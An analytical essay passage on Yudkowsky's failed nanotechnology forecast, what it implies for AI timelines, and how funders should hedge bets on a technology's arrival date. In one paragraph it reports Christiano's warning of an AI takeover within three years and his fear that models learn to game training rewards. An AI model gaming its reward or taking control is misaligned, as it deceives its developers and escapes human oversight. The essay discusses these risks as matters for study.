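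The Foresight Institute, for example, had treated AI as part of its subject from the start, because *Engines of Creation* had presented automated design as the way to make complicated molecular machines. In 2009 the institute was already sponsoring a research roadmap for human-level AI. About ten years later, its *Accelerating Toward Futures of Existential Hope* asked donors to support both AI and nanotechnology, including $30,000 towards international workshops on AI coordination. The institute was still running technical workshops on molecular machines, one of them chaired by the Nobel-winning chemist Fraser Stoddart.

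By mid-2025, Foresight Institute was offering $5 million a year in grants to help advanced AI go well, about six times its total revenue in 2013. It sought projects in 39 areas, including automated security testing and ways for AI systems to cooperate safely. It also offered quick grants of around $10,000 each for molecular nanotechnology.

In 2026 the Foresight Institute marked its fortieth anniversary by opening centres for AI projects in Berlin and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* put its total grants at around $3 million a year and listed nanotechnology last of seven areas. Grants for AI safety were larger than those for nanotechnology and research on ageing.

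In a new call for proposals, which closed on 31 October 2026, Foresight Institute moved nanotechnology into a group of subjects it described as "the work a good AI transition makes possible". In the detailed section, *AI-first science*, it recalled that *Engines of Creation* had paired an engine of creation with an engine of design, and said that the design engine had arrived while the engine of creation lagged behind. It asked for AI tools to design and simulate molecular machines, and welcomed work on defences and safety.

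Earlier in the year Foresight had exempted nanotechnology projects from its AI safety criteria, but the October call has no such exemption. Reviewers judge a proposal for a molecular machine partly on how much it would reduce existential risk from AI and on whether the team could make real progress before human-level AI arrives.

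## Does the failed forecast count against today's AI forecasts?

By 2022 Yudkowsky's forecast about AI was as grim as his old one about nanotechnology. He thought that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, was almost certain to kill everyone, and that humanity could only hope to "die with dignity". In June of that year, Garfinkel compared the two forecasts in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He worried that many people, especially newcomers, believed the AI forecast mainly because Yudkowsky had made it. He thought they should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other clever person who had spent a long time on AI risk.

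### What Garfinkel argued

Garfinkel gave several reasons for still counting Yudkowsky's 1999 belief about nanotechnology. It closely resembled his belief about AI, because both times he was far more confident than most people that a new technology would soon wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky had thought a great deal about nanotechnology and was already deeply involved with the people who discussed it. It was also unclear when he had stopped believing the forecast.

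Garfinkel's next example came from 2001, when Yudkowsky apparently believed that his small team could build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The Singularity Institute was designing a programming language, Flare, for the project. Garfinkel thought these two forecasts had clearly failed and that his later examples were more open to dispute. In a 2008 debate with Hanson about how AI would arrive, for instance, Yudkowsky expected a small team in a basement to find a few deep insights and write an AI that could reprogram itself. Progress since then has depended on huge amounts of data and computing power, which Hanson had stressed more than Yudkowsky did.

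Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky had "some tendency toward expressing dramatic views with excessive confidence". He objected to Yudkowsky's near certainty, but he still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a few per cent. He called that extremely high and thought this existential risk might deserve more attention than any other.

### Youth, selection and pioneers

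Garfinkel acknowledged that Yudkowsky was about twenty when he last updated the 1999 essay. One reply was that everyone has written something like a bad school essay on, say, nuclear power, and that this one deserved no more attention. Garfinkel rejected the comparison because very few teenagers decide on their own that a new technology will probably kill everyone within ten years, then found an organisation and devote years of their working lives to preventing it.

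This shows that Yudkowsky meant what he said, so the forecast is fair evidence of how he reasoned in 2000. It's weaker evidence of how he reasoned in 2022, because people learn from their mistakes, and he had publicly disowned his work from before 2003. But Garfinkel noted that Yudkowsky's writing about his early mistakes mainly explained why he had been slow to fear AI. As far as Garfinkel knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly examined why his dates had been wrong. An explanation would help readers decide whether to trust his later forecasts.

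Selection is a more serious problem, because a list of anyone's worst predictions makes that person look like a bad forecaster. Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" in the heading above them. He also thought there was about an even chance that he would later want to correct something in the post.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a different objection in a reply to Garfinkel's post. He argued that most people with clean records have never made a big claim, and that for anyone who breaks new ground "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He thought the main reason to defer to someone like Yudkowsky was to learn which ideas to take seriously, not to copy exact probabilities. The people around Yudkowsky had moved strongly towards his views on AI over the previous decade, and Ngo considered this much better evidence than anything on Garfinkel's list.

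Garfinkel replied that someone can be unusually original without giving unusually reliable probabilities. By 2022 most of the people he was writing for already took AI risk seriously, so the remaining question for them was how large it was. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident, and gave Yudkowsky's overall picture of AI perhaps a 15 or 20% chance of being right.

Ngo's defence works better for AI than for nanotechnology. Yudkowsky helped found the study of AI risk, but he did not pioneer molecular manufacturing. Drexler had been working on it since before Yudkowsky was born. Yudkowsky took Drexler's date and moved it earlier, so his mistake did not come from developing a new idea.

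### One page of dates

One way to avoid the problem of selection is to look at every forecast in one place. Yudkowsky listed dates for seven technologies in the appendix to the 2000 plan, on the same page as the nanotechnology forecast. All the dates assumed that progress would continue at its current pace.

| Technology | Date given in 2000 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology | 2010 | missed |
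| First adults with brains re-engineered for greater rationality | 2015 | missed |
| Headbands that join a mind to a computer | 2020 | missed |
| AI | 2020 | missed |
| First people with brains altered in childhood begin to contribute | 2030 | open |
| Uploading | 2040 | open |
| Widespread uploading | 2060 | open |

All four dates that have passed were too early. The 2030 date will almost certainly be too early as well, because those children would have needed their treatment years ago. One optimistic young man made all the guesses in one sitting, so the errors aren't independent, but they're better evidence than a single miss that someone else picked out.

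Yudkowsky used "AI" to mean a seed AI that had already surpassed people, which he called "AI - the full Singularity". Nothing like that existed in 2020, when the most impressive language programs could continue a piece of text fairly convincingly. It still doesn't exist in 2026, although AI now writes software and proves theorems that mathematicians had failed for decades to prove.

Under his own forecasts, the absence of assemblers is a much bigger surprise than the absence of the Singularity. He gave no range for the AI date, but the earlier calculation of the race used a guessed standard deviation of eight years. That implies about a 19% chance that the Singularity would not have happened by the end of 2026, so its absence is a surprise of about 2.4 bits. His nanotechnology curve implies less than one chance in a thousand that assemblers would still not exist, so their absence is a surprise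 of more than ten bits.

Yudkowsky's forecast was also early compared with those of other people who thought about AI. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, part of an online course on Bostrom's 2014 book, reports that 82% of those polled at a 2006 conference thought human-level AI was more than fifty years away or would never come. At a 2009 conference for enthusiasts, the median estimate was 2040, with a 10% chance by 2020. Even the enthusiasts therefore considered Yudkowsky's midpoint an unusually early date.

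The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who popularised the idea of the Singularity, avoided this problem by giving a wide range. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, recalled saying in 1993 that he would be surprised if the Singularity happened before 2005 or after 2030, and stood by the estimate. That range ends four years from now. A range that wide is less useful for planning a project, but it honestly described what anyone knew.

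### Speed and distance

In 2000, anyone forecasting when the assembler would arrive had no working prototype to study and no record of improvement to extrapolate from. Yudkowsky's 1999 essay relied on laboratory news and an argument about information. He wrote that with a time machine, people could fetch the recipe for a suitable protein, only "100K of information", and have nanotechnology by the next day. That may be true, but it doesn't show when the recipe would be found, since even a short recipe can take a century to find.

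He used a similar argument about AI in the 2008 debate. A person's genome takes up less than a gigabyte, which he took as a sign that a mind might need only a small program. Garfinkel accepted that a system as capable as a person might need no more than about ten million lines of code, but replied that this shows little about how much computing power producing such a system would take, or whether a few insights would be enough.

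Even in 2000, AI had a measured trend in a necessary input, computing power, and assemblers did not. Moravec had used that trend in his 1988 book *Mind Children* to forecast when AI would arrive. He estimated that a humanlike machine would need ten trillion operations a second, and expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argued that forecasting AI's arrival by comparison with the brain or evolution never works. Some commenters replied that he had been unfair to Moravec. One commenter estimated that computers had reached the necessary speed by 2008, but no human-level AI followed. Another, Carl Shulman, argued that forecasts based on measured inputs do relatively well, provided they count researchers and time as well as computing power.

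So the trend correctly predicted the hardware, but not what people would be able to do with it. By 2026 forecasters could directly measure what AI systems can do. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates the longest task that the best systems complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reported that this reached three hours in April 2026. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. AI companies' revenue also gives a rough measure of whether the systems are useful outside tests.

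The comparable figures for mechanosynthesis are the success rates of the Ottawa team's carbon placements, which appeared only in 2025 and 2026. They are the first that anyone could use to start a trend line.

AI forecasters still can't say how far there is to go. With assemblers, people could estimate how accurate each placement would have to be, though they had no idea how fast accuracy was improving. People can measure how fast AI is improving, but nobody knows what score on which test would mean that a system could do every job or improve itself without help. FrontierMath is nearly useless for this now that AI solves almost all of it.

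### How AI forecasts have scored

Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared eighteen months of forecasts with what happened and found that most people had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated it the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
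|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's task length at 80% success | most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
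| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about AI than most of the others, but his forecasts were still too low on the first two. AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. A December 2024 survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions worth a million dollars each. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the prize problems, on the equations of fluid flow. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%.

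AI has reached some milestones sooner than forecasters expected. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, experts in 2022 expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, but it did so in 2025. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a review of one forecaster's ten predictions for the year, found by August that AI had already overtaken at least one of them. The forecaster had doubted that AI would soon play a video game as hard as Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old. One AI model finished a Pokémon game in May, and another finished one in June in about fifty hours.

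Some evidence points the other way. Open Philanthropy (2023) cited a 2021 analysis of 64 settled AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Any such bias has since reversed. Todd explains his own slow forecasts by saying that progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last.

Confident claims by famous people have done worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows what it calls the "loudest" public predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five, and four had failed:

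- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had expected AI to replace radiologists by 2021.
- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025.
- Musk had expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

The fifth prediction was the Olympiad medal. The ledger has the same weakness as Garfinkel's list, because choosing prominent predictions favours extreme ones. Its results are also roughly consistent with Todd's finding that company leaders were the main group to err on the optimistic side, and only slightly. He suggested reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months. That delay is much shorter than the one in nanotechnology, where forecasters gave 2010 as the date and nobody had an assembler sixteen years later.

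Most of these forecasts covered only the next year or two and concerned test scores or revenue, whereas the nanotechnology forecasts predicted, ten or twenty years ahead, a machine that would remake the economy. Todd correctly forecast that AI would make little difference to economic output or employment by 2026, so its success on tests hasn't yet transformed the economy. A good record over eighteen months is much weaker evidence for a forecaster's date for superintelligence than for their predictions about the next eighteen months.

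The direction of the revisions also matters. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology moved its date about a year later every year, while AI forecasters have lately moved the other way. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports on LEAP, a regular survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In spring 2026, both groups expected AI to have a larger impact than they had nine months earlier. Yudkowsky also moved his nanotechnology date earlier, from 2012 to 2010, so that alone doesn't guarantee a forecast is right. But he was responding to press reports and announced investments, whereas AI forecasters have seen AI pass scores they had written down in advance.

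### From three years to 2050

AI researchers still disagree widely about what comes next. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", *Forbes Australia* reported. Christiano fears that training rewards models for scoring well and they are learning to game the scoring instead of helping people.

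LEAP asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The questions differ, because an AI might take control before it could do every desk job, and Christiano named a period of high risk rather than a most likely date. But the gap is still large. If the chance of reaching the milestone were the same each year, a median of 2050 would imply only about an 8% chance of reaching it within three years.

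Todd's results covered forecasts by LEAP's own experts and superforecasters, so they suggest that the panel may expect progress to be too slow, though they don't show by how much. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and it reached 94% about thirteen months later. That is roughly five times faster than he expected, but it doesn't justify dividing the wait until 2050 by five. FrontierMath has a fixed list of problems, and a claim about every occupation also covers work that nobody has managed to turn into a test.

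By these dates, Yudkowsky's old forecast for AI looks much closer than his forecast for nanotechnology. In 2000 he expected to wait twenty years for AI and ten for nanotechnology. If AI reaches LEAP's milestone in 2030, the wait will have been one and a half times as long as he expected, and if it does so in 2050, two and a half times. The Singularity he had in mind would probably take longer still. Snodin's median of around 2110 would make the wait for nanotechnology eleven times as long as he expected, if assemblers are possible at all. Being off by a factor of two and a half is bad, but plenty of engineering projects have done as badly.

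### What one miss is worth

The failed forecast is most informative about Yudkowsky's confidence. Suppose a reader thinks he is equally likely to be a careful forecaster, whose 95% ranges miss one time in twenty, or an overconfident one, whose 95% ranges miss half the time. His 95% range for nanotechnology missed, which is ten times more likely if he is overconfident, so the reader should now be about 91% sure that he is, or at least that he was in 2000. Allowing for his age at the time and more than two decades of practice since would lower that figure, but the other missed dates on the same page would raise it.

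How much the failed forecast changes a reader's view of AI depends on how much that reader relied on Yudkowsky. For example, a reader might give one fifth of the weight to a 99% chance of extinction, on Yudkowsky's word, and four fifths to a 5% chance, on everyone else's, for a combined estimate of about 24%. If the reader follows Garfinkel and halves Yudkowsky's weight, the estimate falls to about 14%. If the reader follows Ngo, keeping the weight but cutting the overconfident 99% to 50%, it also falls to 14%. A reader who never relied on Yudkowsky has no reason to change the estimate.

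The failed nanotechnology forecast matters less now than it would have in 2000, because concern about AI is widespread, whereas most of the people who feared nanotechnology then had read the same book. But Yudkowsky and Bostrom did more than anyone else to develop and spread the arguments for AI risk, so agreement among people who learned the subject from them is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their views independently. Garfinkel called this a deference cascade, and also warned that people who spend years on AI risk are likely to be those who already thought it was high.

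The failed forecast bears much less on how dangerous AI is. Events in 2010 and 2020 tested Yudkowsky's date for assemblers but not his claim that assemblers would be deadly, because nobody had any. The two arguments for danger do seem to share the assumption that everything would arrive at once. Nanowar required fast copying, finished weapons and capable software within a short period. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky expected an AI to take some years to reach a critical point, then raise economic output between a hundredfold and a millionfold on the way to nanotechnology, and further afterwards.

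So far AI has arrived gradually and in public, through products that companies sell and measure, so readers can reasonably discount scenarios in which a small, hidden project suddenly leaps ahead. Defenders of Yudkowsky reply that a transition lasting a year would still be fast enough to be disastrous, and that today's large, general systems are closer to what he expected than to what Hanson expected. Christiano's worry does not depend on a sudden leap, and researchers can look for the behaviour he describes in existing AI systems, which they could not do with assemblers because none existed.

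The failed nanotechnology forecast should hardly change when a reader in 2026 expects advanced AI to arrive. In 2000, it would have been reasonable to expect AI later than enthusiasts predicted, given their record on other technologies. Since then, hundreds of forecasting questions about AI itself have been resolved, and the developments in recent ones have mostly come earlier than forecasters expected. That record is better evidence about today's AI forecasts than a failed forecast from another field. The nanotechnology mistake is still a good reason to ask anyone who names a year for superintelligence how much probability they put on later years.

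## What does the case teach about betting on one technology's date?

A funder who acts on a wrong forecast of a technology's date can lose most of its budget's value, while the forecaster loses some reputation. A small model shows how large the funder's loss can be.

### A budget with a date in it

Suppose a funder has one budget for the next twenty years and can spend it in two ways. Dated work helps only if a particular technology arrives within the twenty years, as safety rules for assemblers would. General work, such as training people to study catastrophes of every kind, helps in any case. The model assumes that:

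- the technology arrives within the period with probability *p*;
- dated work is worth four times as much as general work if the technology arrives, and nothing if it doesn't;
- returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of the money spent on one kind of work adds the same amount of value;
- the funder chooses the split once and keeps to it.

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt 2015) uses logarithmic returns for problems of unknown difficulty. The argument is that if a problem might need ten people or ten thousand, going from ten people to twenty is about as likely to solve it as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

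If *x* is the share of the budget that goes to dated work, its expected value is 4*p* ln *x* + ln(1 − *x*). An extra dollar of dated work adds value at the rate 4*p*/*x*, and an extra dollar of general work at the rate 1/(1 − *x*). The two rates are equal at the best split, since otherwise the funder could gain by moving a dollar from one to the other. Solving for *x* gives 4*p*/(4*p* + 1).

A funder who thinks *p* is 95% therefore puts 3.8/4.8, or 79%, into dated work. Yudkowsky gave nanotechnology about that chance of arriving by 2020. If the true chance was 20%, the best share was 0.8/1.8, or 44%. The cost of the mistake takes three steps to work out:

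1. With *p* at 20%, the best split is worth 0.8 ln 0.444 + ln 0.556, or −1.237. (The numbers are negative because the whole budget counts as 1, and only the differences between them matter.)
2. The 79% split is worth 0.8 ln 0.792 + ln 0.208, or −1.756, which is 0.519 lower.
3. Multiplying the whole budget by *b* changes its value by 1.8 ln *b*. That equals −0.519 when *b* is 0.75.

So the funder with the wrong probability does only as well as a funder with the right one and three quarters of the money. The mistake wastes a quarter of the budget. The same steps give the waste for other mistakes:

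| Funder believes | Dated share | Waste if truth is 95% | Waste if truth is 20% | Waste if truth is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 79% | none | 25% | 70% |
| 20% | 44% | 22% | none | 29% |
| 2% | 7% | 79% | 40% | none |

The weight of four is arbitrary, but it matters less than it seems. With a weight of one or ten, a funder who puts the probability at 95% when it is really 20% still wastes about a fifth of the budget. If the true probability is 2%, the waste is 44% with a weight of one and 78% with a weight of ten.

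The table also shows that dismissing a technology that then arrives can waste as much as counting on one that doesn't.

### What the work left behind

The model treats dated work as worthless once the date has passed. But people who prepare for a danger that never comes still learn things and meet one another. Suppose half of every dollar spent on dated work also counts as general work. The 79% split then wastes about 24% of the budget, rather than 70%, if the true chance was 2%, and almost nothing if it was 20%. The circle's loss from its wrong dates therefore depends largely on how much of the dated work it could reuse.

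People were the easiest part of the earlier work to reuse for AI. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Drexler all applied what they knew about dangerous technologies to it. They also continued to treat human extinction as a subject to study, with a list of causes and rough odds for each. Nanotechnology topped Bostrom's 2002 list, but the method worked just as well after AI took its place.

The community's discussions also shifted easily to AI. Five weeks after Yudkowsky posted his plan to the Extropians, according to Timelines, a mailing list called SL4 opened for discussion of superintelligent AI and existential risks. In 2009 the Singularity Institute founded Less Wrong, an online forum that became a main meeting place for people worried about AI. Some of the institute's papers from that year applied the old concerns to AI. One was called "Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions". Another proposed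 in its title that futurists replace storytelling with "heavy-tailed" probability distributions, which give substantial probability to extreme outcomes, as Yudkowsky's nanotechnology curve had not.

The institute survived, though for years only barely. *SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor's study of its tax filings, found that it ended 2004 with a balance of about $32,000. Yudkowsky had hoped in his plan that Silicon Valley millionaires would take up the cause and eventually become its main source of money, and they did. In 2007 three donors, including the investor Peter Thiel, gave a total of $323,000. Thiel and Kurzweil had helped the institute start its annual Singularity Summit the year before, and by 2010 the event was making a surplus.

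The guidelines for replicators and the restrictions for nanofactories found no similar later use, because nobody has built either device. Their underlying principle, that a dangerous machine should depend on something its operators can withhold, also applies to AI, but people who work on AI could have thought of an off switch without the guidelines.

Assuming that half the work was reusable therefore overstates how much of the center's work could be reused and may understate how much of the institute's could. Yudkowsky's reason for hurrying no longer held once the nanotechnology forecast failed, but the question of how to give a self-improving AI good goals remained.

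### What a hedge would have looked like in 2000

In 2000 a funder could have heard at least three opinions about assemblers. Yudkowsky gave them a 95% chance of arriving by 2020. Foresight called the full technology "still decades away", which might mean 25%. A chemist who agreed with Smalley might have said 2%. The average is about 41%. Only the average matters in this model, because expected value rises linearly with the probability *p*.

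A funder who used 41% would have put 62% of the budget into dated work. That is still most of the budget, but the waste would have fallen from 25% to 6% if the true chance was 20%, and from 70% to 49% if it was 2%. To get this improvement, the funder only had to give some weight to people outside the circle, and nobody had to be right about the chemistry.

Yudkowsky thought $300,000 would keep his institute going for three years. The general share of that sum, 38%, is $114,000, or $38,000 a year, which is one modest salary. A sensible use of it would have been to pay someone to keep a public record of how close the experiments were getting and to look into other ways humanity might come to ruin, but no one had that job.

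With so little money, it makes more sense to ask whether the whole circle was hedged than whether each organisation was. It was partly hedged, since Foresight wrote rules for a distant technology, Freitas worked out physical limits, and the Singularity Institute turned to AI. But the circle had no shared budget, and no one was planning for a world in which assemblers had still not arrived by 2026. A group that had mostly learned the subject from one book was unlikely to include someone who would.

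### Would spreading the dates have helped?

The most obvious advice is to prepare for several possible arrival dates. The philosopher Toby Ord made this case for AI in *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026 by Forethought, a research group that studies how the world might handle advanced AI. Ord argues that experts disagree too much for anyone to hold a narrow range of dates, and that even people known for early dates don't hold one. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks 2028 is the most likely year for AI to match top experts at nearly every mental task. But he gives it only a 27% chance of arriving by then and a 10% chance of taking more than about twenty-five years. By contrast, in 2000 Yudkowsky gave nanotechnology less than a 5% chance of taking more than twenty years.

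Ord's median for AI that could take over the world is 2038, with an 80% range from three years to a hundred. He thinks governments should prepare more for an early arrival, but he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be betting on an early arrival instead of just hedging against it. He recommends that they also do work that takes five years or more to have an effect, such as founding a research field or writing a book. A book needs about five years to have an effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at one in five, so a new book would keep 80% of its expected value, though Ord once thought it was too late to write another.

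He also warns that most people take a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. If a community names a year and the prediction fails, people may dismiss its other views too. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology took that risk when it tied its whole case to 2015 and 2020.

Spreading work over several dates need not mean matching effort to probability, however. Cotton-Barratt compared safety work for AI that comes "soon", within twenty years, with work for AI that comes twenty to seventy years out. He collected estimates from a handful of researchers and multiplied the median answers:

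- Early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival.
- Work done now was 1.5 times as relevant to an early arrival, because people can see more clearly what it will need.
- The late problem would receive ten times as many resources in total, so an extra hour spent on the early one would count ten times as much.

The product is 3.3, so extra work on the less likely early case was worth about three times as much as extra work on the late case. In a second model, where work done now attracts more work later, work on the late case was about one and a half times as valuable. The estimates varied widely, with the ratio of resources alone ranging from 1.4 to 30.

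The nanotechnology case calls the tenfold ratio into question. That ratio depends on more people joining the work as time passes. This happened with AI, but the people working on the risks of assemblers left, and hardly anyone replaced them. If the late problem gets half as many resources as the early one, instead of ten times as many, the product falls from 3.3 to about 0.17, and work on the late case becomes six times as valuable as work on the early one. Cotton-Barratt, whose report thanks Drexler among others for comments, conversation or estimates, saw part of this danger. He wrote that if work on early arrival grew too large and too confident, it might look silly when nothing happened, and make it harder to get attention for the later and likelier case.

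People still disagree about whether to bet on a particular date for AI. A reply to *Broad Timelines* on Less Wrong accepts that forecasts should be wide but argues that most people should still focus on early dates. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Toby Ord agreed that work focused on early dates has special advantages, since it is more concrete and fewer people do it. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of the conversation, he wants a portfolio that would hold up whether human-level AI came next year or after 2040.

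The center would have benefited more than anyone else in the circle from considering a range of dates, since even its scenario project gave every story the same deadline.

### Would checkpoints have helped?

Another lesson is to write down in advance what would change the forecast. The center could have announced in 2003 that it would halve its odds for 2015 if nobody had pressed a carbon atom into place on diamond by 2008. Instead, over those five years the predicted dates moved back by about five years, and Treder, reviewing that record in 2008, wrote that "uncertainty is being removed". With a checkpoint, someone would also have had to measure how fast the experiments were improving, which nobody was doing.

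Organisations rarely review themselves this way, especially when their appeal depends on urgency. Muehlhauser describes a similar case involving a group of funders. In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a report for the Scaife Foundation on why conservative legal organisations in America were doing badly. It faulted them for, among other things, organising by region and relying on local businesses. Several foundations withdrew money from the activities it criticised, and by the 1990s they were funding the ones it recommended. Horowitz's critique went to the people who funded the work, whereas the center reviewed itself.

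Checkpoints on progress toward assemblers would have made no difference to the Singularity Institute's most important change of mind, which came from thinking harder about AI while the predicted dates for nanotechnology still looked plausible. People could have learned from missed checkpoints that they had less reason to hurry, but not that the AI they proposed as a remedy was dangerous.

### Would durable work have been better?

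People can also favour work that stays useful if the technology arrives later than expected. In 2000, the circle could have tested much of its work by asking who would use it in 2020 if nobody had built an assembler. The replicator rules would have failed that test, while the sessions on guiding a machine's goals would have passed.

The question would also have made the toxicity of nanoparticles, which the circle found dull, seem more important. In 2008 Treder was pleased that the public had come to see it as "still important but less critical" than an arms race or mass surveillance, although nanoparticles were the only one of these hazards that people could already buy.

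Muehlhauser's history of free-market economics shows how people can prepare without betting on a date. A small group of thinkers met in 1938, formed a society in 1947 and spent decades working out policies that few governments wanted. Those policies were ready when high inflation and unemployment discredited the prevailing approach in the 1970s. Muehlhauser adds that luck played a very large part, and that the ideas suited big businesses and rich people, who could pay to spread them. People who worry about extinction have no such natural backers, so the example shows that this kind of preparation can work but gives little idea of how often it does.

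Durable work also has a drawback. If assemblers had arrived in 2010, a world with excellent general research but no rules for replicators would have been badly prepared. The table's weight of four accounts for this, because help aimed at the actual emergency is worth more than general help.

### Should anyone speed up one danger to beat another?

In the model, the worst outcome is wasted money. Yudkowsky's plan to build AI before nanotechnology arrived could have done much worse, because he gave AI an even chance of ending badly. If the replicator rules had turned out to be useless, the people who drafted them would have lost only a weekend in Monterey. But if people had rushed to build a superintelligence and then learned that assemblers were decades away, they could not have undone it.

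Others kept making the argument after he had become more careful. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a satirical post on a forum for effective altruists, lists Bostrom, Kurzweil and Ben Goertzel among them. Goertzel, who was the Singularity Institute's director of research in 2009, proposed an "AGI Nanny" to watch over humanity while it developed dangerous technologies.

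The post then takes the reasoning to an absurd conclusion. It assumes 10⁵² possible future lives and a one in 10⁴⁰ chance that rushing to build a friendly AI would save them, which works out to a trillion lives saved on average. At $3,000 a life, it concludes that the world should spend $3 quadrillion. The writer jokingly asks for a million dollars a year of that, preferably deposited in a Swiss account.

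The joke works because the multiplication is correct but the probability is invented. It is a little unfair to Yudkowsky, whose case rested on a danger he thought likely, not on a tiny chance of a vast reward. But both arguments are flawed because they use a number that nobody can check, in Yudkowsky's case a date, to make an extreme action look obligatory.

The record supports a rule that people shouldn't speed up a technology they think may kill everyone unless they could defend the date of the other danger to someone who hasn't read the same sources. Yudkowsky's date would not have met that condition in 2000, when Foresight itself said "decades". The rule shouldn't cover every technology. Bostrom wanted people to speed up technologies that protect against the dangerous ones, and a better vaccine or detector does little damage if the threat comes later than expected.

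### The case for overconfidence

All this advice would have made the circle more sensible. It might also have prevented the most useful thing that anyone in it did.

The model can also be applied to AI in 2000. Going by the 2006 conference poll, a careful planner might have put the chance of human-level AI by 2020 at 2%. The best share for AI work would then be about 7%, or about $22,000 of the $300,000 that Yudkowsky wanted, which would not have been enough to open an institute. Yudkowsky opened one because he thought the world was about to end. As a result, a few people were working full time on how to make a superhuman AI safe years before the subject had any standing.

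Drexler put off writing about AI safety for decades, although he knew the subject and had already written a famous book. Yudkowsky, working to an urgent but mistaken deadline, had published a book-length attempt by 2001.

Starting early matters a great deal when a field grows by recruiting. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts the past growth of the effective altruism community at 10 to 25% a year. At those rates, a community that starts five years later will be 38% to 67% smaller at any later date. Ord recalls not knowing what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance" when they met, about ten years before Ord wrote. The field now has hundreds of practitioners.

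Cotton-Barratt explains why so few people volunteer to work early on a possible danger. Even when early work is the right choice, in most cases the danger won't come early, and the work will "very likely look like it was a waste of time afterwards". Reasonable people avoid such work, and those who take it on tend to greatly overestimate how likely the danger is. A field that screened out everyone with poor calibration might therefore never begin.

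This seems right, and it counts against any funder who would only support people with cautious forecasts, but two facts limit it. First, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology worked with the same urgency and the same focus on one technology, yet little of its work proved useful. Overconfidence got both organisations started, but what they left behind differed because of their subjects, which neither chose by careful comparison. Second, people could reach AI risk without setting a date, as Bostrom did in 2002, though he had a university career to support him and was not trying to found an institute.

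The two lessons are easier to reconcile if different people follow them. An enthusiast can stake everything on one date, as long as the funder doesn't believe in the same date for the same reasons. Forethought arrives at a similar division for AI by different reasoning. It thinks people who can do useful research now should mostly prepare for AI arriving early, while funders have more effect if AI takes longer, because large sums take years to spend well. It adds that research aimed at early dates builds a community that can move to other problems, as the institute's staff and readers did. The arrangement fails if the enthusiasts persuade the funder, which was a risk in this small circle, where enthusiasts and funders were often friends.

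### Who has drawn on the episode

Muehlhauser studied molecular nanotechnology in 2017 while working for Open Philanthropy, a funder that was trying to build up the young field of AI risk. He picked his cases partly because they resembled that field. But the warnings he drew from this case were about publicity and rudeness, not dates.

No funder seems to have publicly cited the episode in 2025 or 2026 to justify how it divided money between AI and other risks. Those who brought it up were mostly writers. The satirical post used it to argue against calculations that rest on enormous stakes. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?*, an essay by someone who studied nanotechnology at university, used it to ask how a field survives when the idea it was founded on turns out to be wrong.

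The essay argues that the US government invested patiently across many projects. The National Nanotechnology Initiative has spent a little over $45 billion since 2001, and it funded chemistry and materials research that did not need assemblers. The essay credits nanoscale research with the particles that carry mRNA vaccines into cells and the quantum dots that colour television screens. It also counts the shrinking of computer chips, which is generous, since chipmakers had their own reasons to shrink them. Still, the Initiative was hedged in a way that Drexler's followers were not, because it could give up the wonders it had promised and keep the research.

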